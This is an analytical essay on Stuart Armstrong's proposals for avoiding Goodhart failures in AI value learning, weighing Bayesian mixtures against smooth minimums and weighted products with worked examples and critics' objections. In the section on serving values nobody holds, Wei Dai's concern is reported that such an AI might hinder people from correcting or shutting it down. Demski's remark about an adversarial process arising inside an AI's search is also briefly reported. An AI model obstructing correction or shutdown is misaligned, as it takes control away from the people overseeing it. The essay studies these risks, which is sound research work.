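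### The left-right robot

Armstrong argued in December 2019 that neglecting a possible value isn't always a mistake. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, it can move one square or stay where it is. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and has no way to learn more. Its best plan is to go to the left square and stay there forever, where it earns an expected reward of 0.501 per turn.

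A difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right square irrelevant, which looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law. Armstrong defends the result by considering someone who cares only about the right square and doesn't yet know which candidate will be more probable. If the robot always backs the likelier candidate, that person has an even chance of a reward on every turn, averaging 0.5 per turn. If the robot walks back and forth, it is on the right square only one turn in four. The person therefore prefers in advance the robot that picks a side, and objects only after learning that it picked the other one.

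The comparison makes sharing look worse than it is. A robot that spends 100 turns at each end before crossing gives each side 100 turns out of every 202, or 0.495 per turn, and longer stays bring this arbitrarily close to 0.5. The choice is therefore between getting about half the reward for certain and having an even chance of getting all of it. Someone whose reward is linear would hardly care which they got, while someone with diminishing returns would take the certain half.

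Armstrong reaches the same conclusion by changing the rewards. Once the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He also discounts future rewards slightly so that the robot has to reach a decision. The robot then visits both squares infinitely often, as long as it assigns each a nonzero probability, because the reward on its current square keeps shrinking until moving to the other becomes worthwhile.

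"Infinitely often" can still mean a very long wait. If the robot is 99% sure of the left square, a turn on the right is worth at most 0.01. With natural logarithms, a turn on the left is worth more than that until the robot has spent e^98 turns there, which is over 10^42. Armstrong notes that the discount can represent a chance of the experiment ending at each turn, in which case the robot would almost certainly never reach the right square.

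Whether linear rewards lead the robot to harm one of the reward functions also depends on the available compromises. Armstrong adds a square that gives the left reward function 0.7 and the right one 0.5. Its expected reward is about 0.60, so the robot goes there even with linear rewards. But if the new square instead gives them 1.5 and −0.1, its expected reward is about 0.70, and the robot chooses it even though this harms one of the two. Armstrong expects the second result when candidate values are directly opposed, such as creating happy lives versus only preventing suffering.

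From these cases he concludes that people shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The AI uses a Bayesian mixture, which averages the candidate reward functions by probability, instead of maximising the likeliest one.
- The right function is among the candidates and gets no penalty for being complicated. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses and human values are not simple.
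- The AI normalises the candidates, so that it doesn't put all its effort into whichever is easiest to raise.
- The AI takes account of any diminishing returns in the true function.

### Diminishing returns are not a minimum

None of these conditions requires a minimum. In the 2019 example, each reward function is concave, meaning that its gains shrink as it grows, and the robot adds the functions together. This encourages variety, but enough of one value can still make up for the complete loss of another. Without discounting, and with equal probabilities, 28 turns on the left square and none on the right score higher than 10 turns on each.

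If friendship cannot replace fun, log-sum-exp is a better model than the sum. With log-sum-exp, 28 turns on one side score 0.69, and extra turns there could never raise the score above 0.693. Ten turns on each side score 4.5.

The difference arises because ELA, the curve from the gridworld experiments that is equivalent to log-sum-exp, levels off at 1, whereas Armstrong's logarithmic rewards add up without limit. A sum of concave functions can therefore protect against the loss of a value, but only if they flatten quickly enough.

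An anonymous commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would bring back a milder form of the original problem. Averaging over several possible rates doesn't obviously help, because the function that flattens most slowly reaches the largest values and dominates the average. Armstrong replied that the AI should renormalise the candidate functions to prevent this.

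His reply corrects for differences in scale but leaves the uncertainty about shape. Suppose an AI can produce up to a million units of something, and its value might grow as √x or as ln(1 + x). At a million units these give 1,000 and about 14, so the square root dominates. Dividing each by its maximum fixes that. But at 1,000 units, the first candidate is at 3% of its maximum and the second at 50%, and the AI still has to decide whether it has produced enough. A smooth minimum leaves a similar uncertainty about how sharp it should be, and its sharpness determined whether the stiff variables were neglected or protected.

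Rohin Shah, writing in his *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that Armstrong's post assumes the AI can't learn more about the true reward function. If it can, committing to the most likely or average candidate is almost always worse than learning more first. Armstrong agreed. If an AI can ask people what they value, a minimum would mostly be useful for the uncertainty that remains after it has asked.

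### Which failures a minimum can prevent

A reader of the 2018 post objected that the method addresses only some kinds of Goodhart failure, and doesn't cover cases where optimisation changes how a known variable relates to what people want, or where an action has perverse effects on variables already known to matter. Armstrong replied that an AI would behave more conservatively if it expected such a change and its utility function included it. He conceded that the model doesn't really deal with adversaries or with human values that change over time.

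David Manheim drew a similar distinction in the discussion of *All I know is Goodhart*, and read Armstrong as dealing with the regressional kind of Goodhart failure. He added that if an AI learns someone's sense of beauty by asking questions, the repeated questions may change the answers, which is a causal failure. If the AI chose its questions to exploit the person's biases, there would also be an adversarial failure.

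One advantage of a minimum against regressional and extremal failures is that an overestimate can't attract the AI's effort just by being large. If an AI overestimates a single value by 10 points, a sum rises by 10, while a hard minimum doesn't rise at all unless that value was the lowest. Underestimates are the corresponding weakness, since the AI can use most of its budget on one value that wrongly appears to be doing badly.

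A minimum does not protect against causal failures. A teacher can raise the lowest grade in a class just by altering it, as easily as they could raise the class average by altering any grade.

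## What objections were raised, and did Armstrong change his mind?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, had challenged Armstrong's confidence in Bayesian mixtures in detail before Armstrong wrote about the left-right robot. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional failures. He argued that it doesn't fully defeat even those, let alone Goodhart's law as a whole.

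Demski starts from the worry behind Goodhart's law, which is that a nearly right goal isn't safe to optimise hard. A mixture averages several nearly right goals, so it is also only nearly right. It may be closer to the truth, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason to think it won't fail.

Demski accepts that maximising the average is the best anyone can do under uncertainty if the AI's probabilities are exactly right. In practice they are only an attempt at good probabilities, and Bayesian methods often lack strong guarantees without realisability, the assumption that one of the candidate hypotheses is true. Without it, the AI's estimates can stay biased however much it learns. For example, if actions the AI rates above 0.99 usually turn out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated learner would lower such ratings, but a Bayesian learner may never do so, because a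 rule for correcting its own final scores is hard to write as a hypothesis about the world.

Even when the true utility is among the candidates, the others can outweigh it. Its weight sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against them, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. By Demski's rough calculation, a candidate needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. Suppose the true utility has a weight of 0.4 and three false ones have 0.2 each, with every utility on a scale from 0 to 1. One plan scores 0 on the true utility and 1 on the others, and another scores 0.55 on all four. The plans' weighted averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so the AI picks the first plan, which is worthless by the true utility, even though the true utility was the most likely candidate.

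The figure of one half depends on all candidates covering the same range, which Armstrong's mean-max normalisation doesn't ensure. If the best and worst outcomes are 1.1 apart on the true utility and 10 apart on the false ones, the true one needs a weight above 0.9.

Demski grants that the worst case is too pessimistic, because candidates are weighted by how well they fit the same evidence and so should agree about a lot. But they agree mainly about familiar situations. A strong optimiser will also search unfamiliar ones, where a plan can score very highly on most candidates and terribly on the rest.

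### A smoothmin of everything

Armstrong replied in the discussion of Demski's post. He agreed that the true utility must be among the candidates, but said it would be in his project, because his procedure constructs the utility function instead of discovering it. He also said the AI needn't foresee every future problem, as long as its goal would lead it to recognise each one as a problem when it arose. He objected that the threshold of one half holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If that utility drops steeply when some key variable is lost, an AI that maximises the mixture will avoid most of that loss.

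He then explained that "resources" was shorthand for his assumption that the best utility function would look like a smoothmin of some features of the world. Since nobody knows which features, he proposed approximating that function by "a smoothmin of all the features, with different weights".

A small example can test this. It has three features, A, B and C, which cannot go below 0, and 12 units of effort, each of which can raise any one feature by 1. A certainly matters. Exactly one of B and C also matters, with a 90% probability that it is B. The true utility is the log-sum-exp smooth minimum of the two features that matter.

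| Goal | A | B | C | Utility if B matters | Utility if C matters | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected smoothmin of the right two | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.69 | 5.47 |
| Weighted smoothmin of all three | 4.80 | 4.70 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 3.10 | 4.58 |

The first row counts against Armstrong's objection, because the AI still sacrifices C even though neither candidate is a plain sum. A unit of effort spent on C adds at most 0.1 to the expected utility, while a unit split between A and B adds at least 0.45. These bounds hold at every sharpness, and for a hard minimum too. To save C, a unit of it would have to be worth at least 4.5 points to the candidate that includes it, but under a smooth minimum it is never worth more than 1. Armstrong's objection therefore requires losses steep enough to make up for a low probability, which is a much stronger condition than nonlinearity.

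The method in the second row does protect C, but it changes the goal. The weighted smoothmin of all the features is never higher than the expected smoothmin of the right ones, so it is a systematically pessimistic estimate. The AI gives up 16% of the expected utility to do much better in one case out of ten. People might well want that trade, but Armstrong gives no reason for it in his comment beyond calling it the best approximation.

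### The weighted product

Later in the same discussion, Demski mentioned a rule that never drives a candidate to zero. It multiplies the candidates together and uses their weights as exponents:

U1^w1 × U2^w2

If either candidate is at zero, the product is zero, so any plan that keeps both above zero is better. Demski expected the rule to have problems of its own and mentioned it only to show that decision theory doesn't force anyone to accept the sacrifice.

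Maximising this product is the same as maximising w1 × ln U1 + w2 × ln U2. Suppose an AI spends x of a budget B on the first value and the rest on the second, each value rises in proportion to the spending on it, and the weights add up to 1. A small increase in spending raises the sum by w1/x per unit if it goes to the first value and by w2/(B − x) per unit if it goes to the second. The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens at x = w1 × B, so each value's share of the budget equals its weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a budget of 10, the AI spends 6 on the first value and 4 on the second.

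The split no longer depends on how much effort it takes to improve each value. In the earlier budget example, where a unit of effort improved the second value 100 times as much as the first, log-sum-exp gave the first value nothing from a budget of 2. The product with equal weights gives it 1 unit from a budget of 2 and 5 units from a budget of 10.

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote with Manheim about the kinds of Goodhart failure, defends the same rule for betting. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines having $100 and an even-odds bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To maximise his expected money, he should stake everything on heads, which leaves him with nothing if it lands tails. He suggests treating the self who will see heads as the owner of $60 and the self who will see tails as the owner of $40. Each self bets its money on its own outcome, the bets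 partly cancel, and he ends up staking $20 on heads. Maximising the expected logarithm of his money gives the same answer.

Garrabrant adds that how the parties are grouped doesn't matter under this rule. That would help with the worry that whoever draws up the list of values controls what a smooth minimum protects. Suppose generosity and reading each have a weight of 0.5 and are equally easy to improve, and someone splits reading into fiction and history with weights of 0.25 each. Reading as a whole still gets half the budget under the product, but under log-sum-exp with the same weights and a budget of 12, its share rises from 50% to 63%.

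The product depends heavily on where zero is, though. Adding 5 to the first value in the budget example makes the AI spend none of its 10 units on that value. Negative numbers cause a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an online explainer of Garrabrant's ideas, handles this with John Nash's model of bargaining, which counts each party's gain over what it would get without a deal and excludes any plan that leaves a party worse off. But one person's values, such as generosity and love of reading, aren't separate parties that could go without a deal, so they have no such starting point. Using the present state of the world instead would fix a zero, but it would score a well-satisfied value and a badly neglected one both at zero.

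### Serving values that nobody holds

Demski worried that an AI would neglect the true utility, while Wei Dai worried that it would devote too much effort to false ones. Wei Dai was responding to *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, in which Armstrong proposed in April 2019 that people should give an AI their best guess at their values and tell it how unsure they are.

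In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid and loses 1 point per turn and 100 if it runs over a baby. It also meets unfamiliar objects, and has learned that people value about one in six of them, at 10 points each. Its best route takes 9 turns and crushes two of these objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If people first said one in twelve, then raised this to one in nine and one in six after the robot's mistakes, the robot can infer that one in six is still too low. If it assumes one in three, it takes a route that risks only one object.

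Dai asked whether the AI would ever determine what people value. Armstrong said not fully, because the values themselves have some "fuzziness" that would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe and human brains. Dai replied that an AI which went on serving values that people might have, but don't, could waste an astronomical amount of resources. It might also hinder people from working out their own values, because once they did, they would want to shut it down or change its goal. If people could reliably switch it off, their safety would depend mostly on that ability.

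Armstrong answered that people could accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if, as he believed, human values have diminishing marginal utility in resources. How good this answer is depends on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose that nine tenths of the resources go to false values, so that a real one gets 100,000 units instead of a million:

| Value of x units | Share of the value lost |
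|---|---|
| x | 90% |
| √x | 68% |
| ln(1 + x) | 17% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | almost none |

A smooth minimum gives diminishing returns when one value rises alone, but not when all the values rise together. If every value rises by 10, log-sum-exp also rises by 10. So if each value is linear in resources, a tenth of the resources yields a tenth of the score, and Dai's objection still applies in full. Armstrong's answer works only if the individual values also have diminishing returns to resources.

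A smooth minimum can also increase the waste. Suppose nobody holds the first value in the budget example, the one that needs more resources. Log-sum-exp still spends 5.34 units on it out of a budget of 10, and 985.5 out of 1,000, because the rule behaves more like a hard minimum as resources grow. The weighted product would never spend a larger share of the budget on the false value than that value's weight, which is half here. The behaviour at large budgets matters most because Dai was thinking about the resources of the universe.

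### The mixture against the minimum

In July 2021 Armstrong himself argued against taking a minimum over candidates. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* contains a model with three kinds of variable:

- Linear variables, which people are happy to trade against each other.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the linear ones are worth nothing.
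- Variables that are disastrous if they become negative, such as those that track suffering.

The AI has a list of possible variables of each kind and knows how many on each list really matter, but not which. Each candidate utility function picks out one possible selection:

U = (sum of its linear variables) × (1 if all its necessary variables are above 0, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) for each of its disastrous variables v)

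The Bayesian mixture averages U over all the selections. If 10 out of 100 possible necessary variables matter, letting any one of the 100 fail reduces the average linear part by 10%, and the AI will do it for a rise of more than 11% in the linear total. The minimum is the lowest U under any selection. Some selection always includes the failed variable, so the AI treats the linear part as worthless.

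Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion variables that might be necessary, only one of which matters. An AI that maximises the minimum would refuse to let any of them fail, however much it could gain by letting one fail. Armstrong thinks the mixture is most likely right in this case.

The minimum behaves even worse when one of these variables has already failed. The score is then 0 however large the linear part is, so the AI would give up nearly all of the linear part for any chance of repairing the failed variable. Suppose the linear total is a million and the AI can cut it to 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a repair. Under the minimum, doing nothing scores 0 and the gamble scores slightly more, so the AI gambles. Under the mixture with 10 out of 100, doing nothing scores 900,000 and the gamble about 0.9, so the AI does nothing.

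A smooth minimum reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With log-sum-exp over the same candidates and a sharpness of 1, doing nothing scores 2.30 and the gamble scores only 0.84, so the AI does nothing. But the AI would still cut the total from a million to 10 for a one-in-10,000 chance of a repair. Rescaling the total so that a million becomes 1 prevents this by making the rule behave almost like the mixture.

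Armstrong admits that he built the mixture with more care than the minimum. A better minimum would have to account for the likely trade-offs, and he thinks this would amount to building the mixture. His conclusion, which he calls "not fully proven", covers smooth minimums too. Someone with a good reason to expect the mixture to cause a problem can ask how bad the problem is and what they would give up to avoid it, and put the answer into the mixture.

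But people may want a minimum because they don't trust their answers to such questions. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied this problem and found in its *AISC team report* (2023) that an AI with ideal beliefs about its own errors avoids regressional failures. In one example, the size of the error varied from action to action, and the best choice had a modest proxy score because the highest scores were mostly error. But a real AI has only an estimate of those ideal beliefs, and a mixture built from that estimate is another proxy. The team doubted that further layers of uncertainty would help, since an AI able to describe its errors better should have done so in the first layer.

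Armstrong had noticed a version of this problem. He wrote in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, which could make the minimum safer in practice, and that an AI might not be able to correct for this. He still leaned towards the mixture.

### Values people hold and guesses about them

The 2021 argument applies mainly to a minimum over guesses about what a person values. If Armstrong values both reading and generosity, an AI that neglects reading will certainly deprive him of something he values. If he values only one of reading and gardening, and the AI doesn't know which, any resources it puts into the other are wasted. A minimum makes sense in the first case if he won't trade one value away for the other, but in the second case it makes sense only as a precaution.

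For values that people do hold, the 2021 model keeps rules that behave like minimums. A single failed necessary variable cancels the whole linear part. The penalty for disastrous variables is another form of smooth minimum, like the ELA curve in the gridworld experiments. Armstrong says any linear variable that people would treat differently at low levels also belongs in either the necessary or the disastrous group.

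Armstrong changed his mind about less than the 2021 post suggests. His 1,005-variable model from 2018 already took an average over guesses and a minimum over the values people hold. He gave up the idea, from his reply to Demski, of taking a smoothmin over every feature that might matter.

The drawback of keeping the two apart is that somebody has to sort the variables correctly. Armstrong notes that miscounting the variables that matter usually does little harm, but misclassifying a necessary variable may lead the AI to sacrifice it and reduce the true utility to zero.

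### Adversaries and missing variables

A commenter on the 2021 post described a case that favours worst-case reasoning. A vehicle has to cross a minefield laid by an opponent who wants to destroy it. If the driver can't predict where the mines are, the driver should plan for the most harmful placement. This seemed to the commenter a lot like using Armstrong's minimum.

The resemblance is only partial. Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which explodes with probability p when driven over. A driver who always takes the left road faces a risk of p if an opponent notices and mines that road. A driver who tosses a coin faces a risk of p/2, wherever the mine is. But a minimum over fixed routes gives no reason to toss the coin, because each road on its own has the same worst case. Demski had made a similar point in 2019, that guarding against adversarial failures seems to require some randomness.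 He pointed to quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. He added that an adversary could arise inside the AI if its search for solutions produced a process with goals of its own.

Neither the mixture nor the minimum helps when an important variable isn't on the list. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose goal includes only world GDP and human survival, where no function of those two variables will make the AI pursue happiness.

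He therefore turned to getting AIs to extend their goals as they learn, which he discussed in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose an AI learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", and then finds that the labels and faces don't always match. It should generate both possible goals, one about faces and one about labels. To combine such goals conservatively, Armstrong suggested, an AI could, for example, "take a log of them and sum them". This ranks outcomes exactly as Demski's product does with equal weights.

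With this, Armstrong returned to a cautious rule over candidates, a year after he had argued for the plain mixture. Part of his reason was that some candidates aren't guesses about a hidden fact. He told AXRP that for most people the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined, but that hardly any of the possible answers lead to a world without art or without people.

The host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of someone who wants a high bank balance. This goal could be extended to wanting a high balance always, or to wanting a low one after some arbitrary date, when the two extensions would become completely opposed. Armstrong would ignore the second unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. He agreed, though, that his rule was "more a placeholder than a full method" and doesn't really work for directly opposed values, such as wanting people to flourish and wanting them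 to suffer. If one value is exactly the negative of the other, at least one of them is always zero or negative, so its logarithm, which the rule needs, is undefined.
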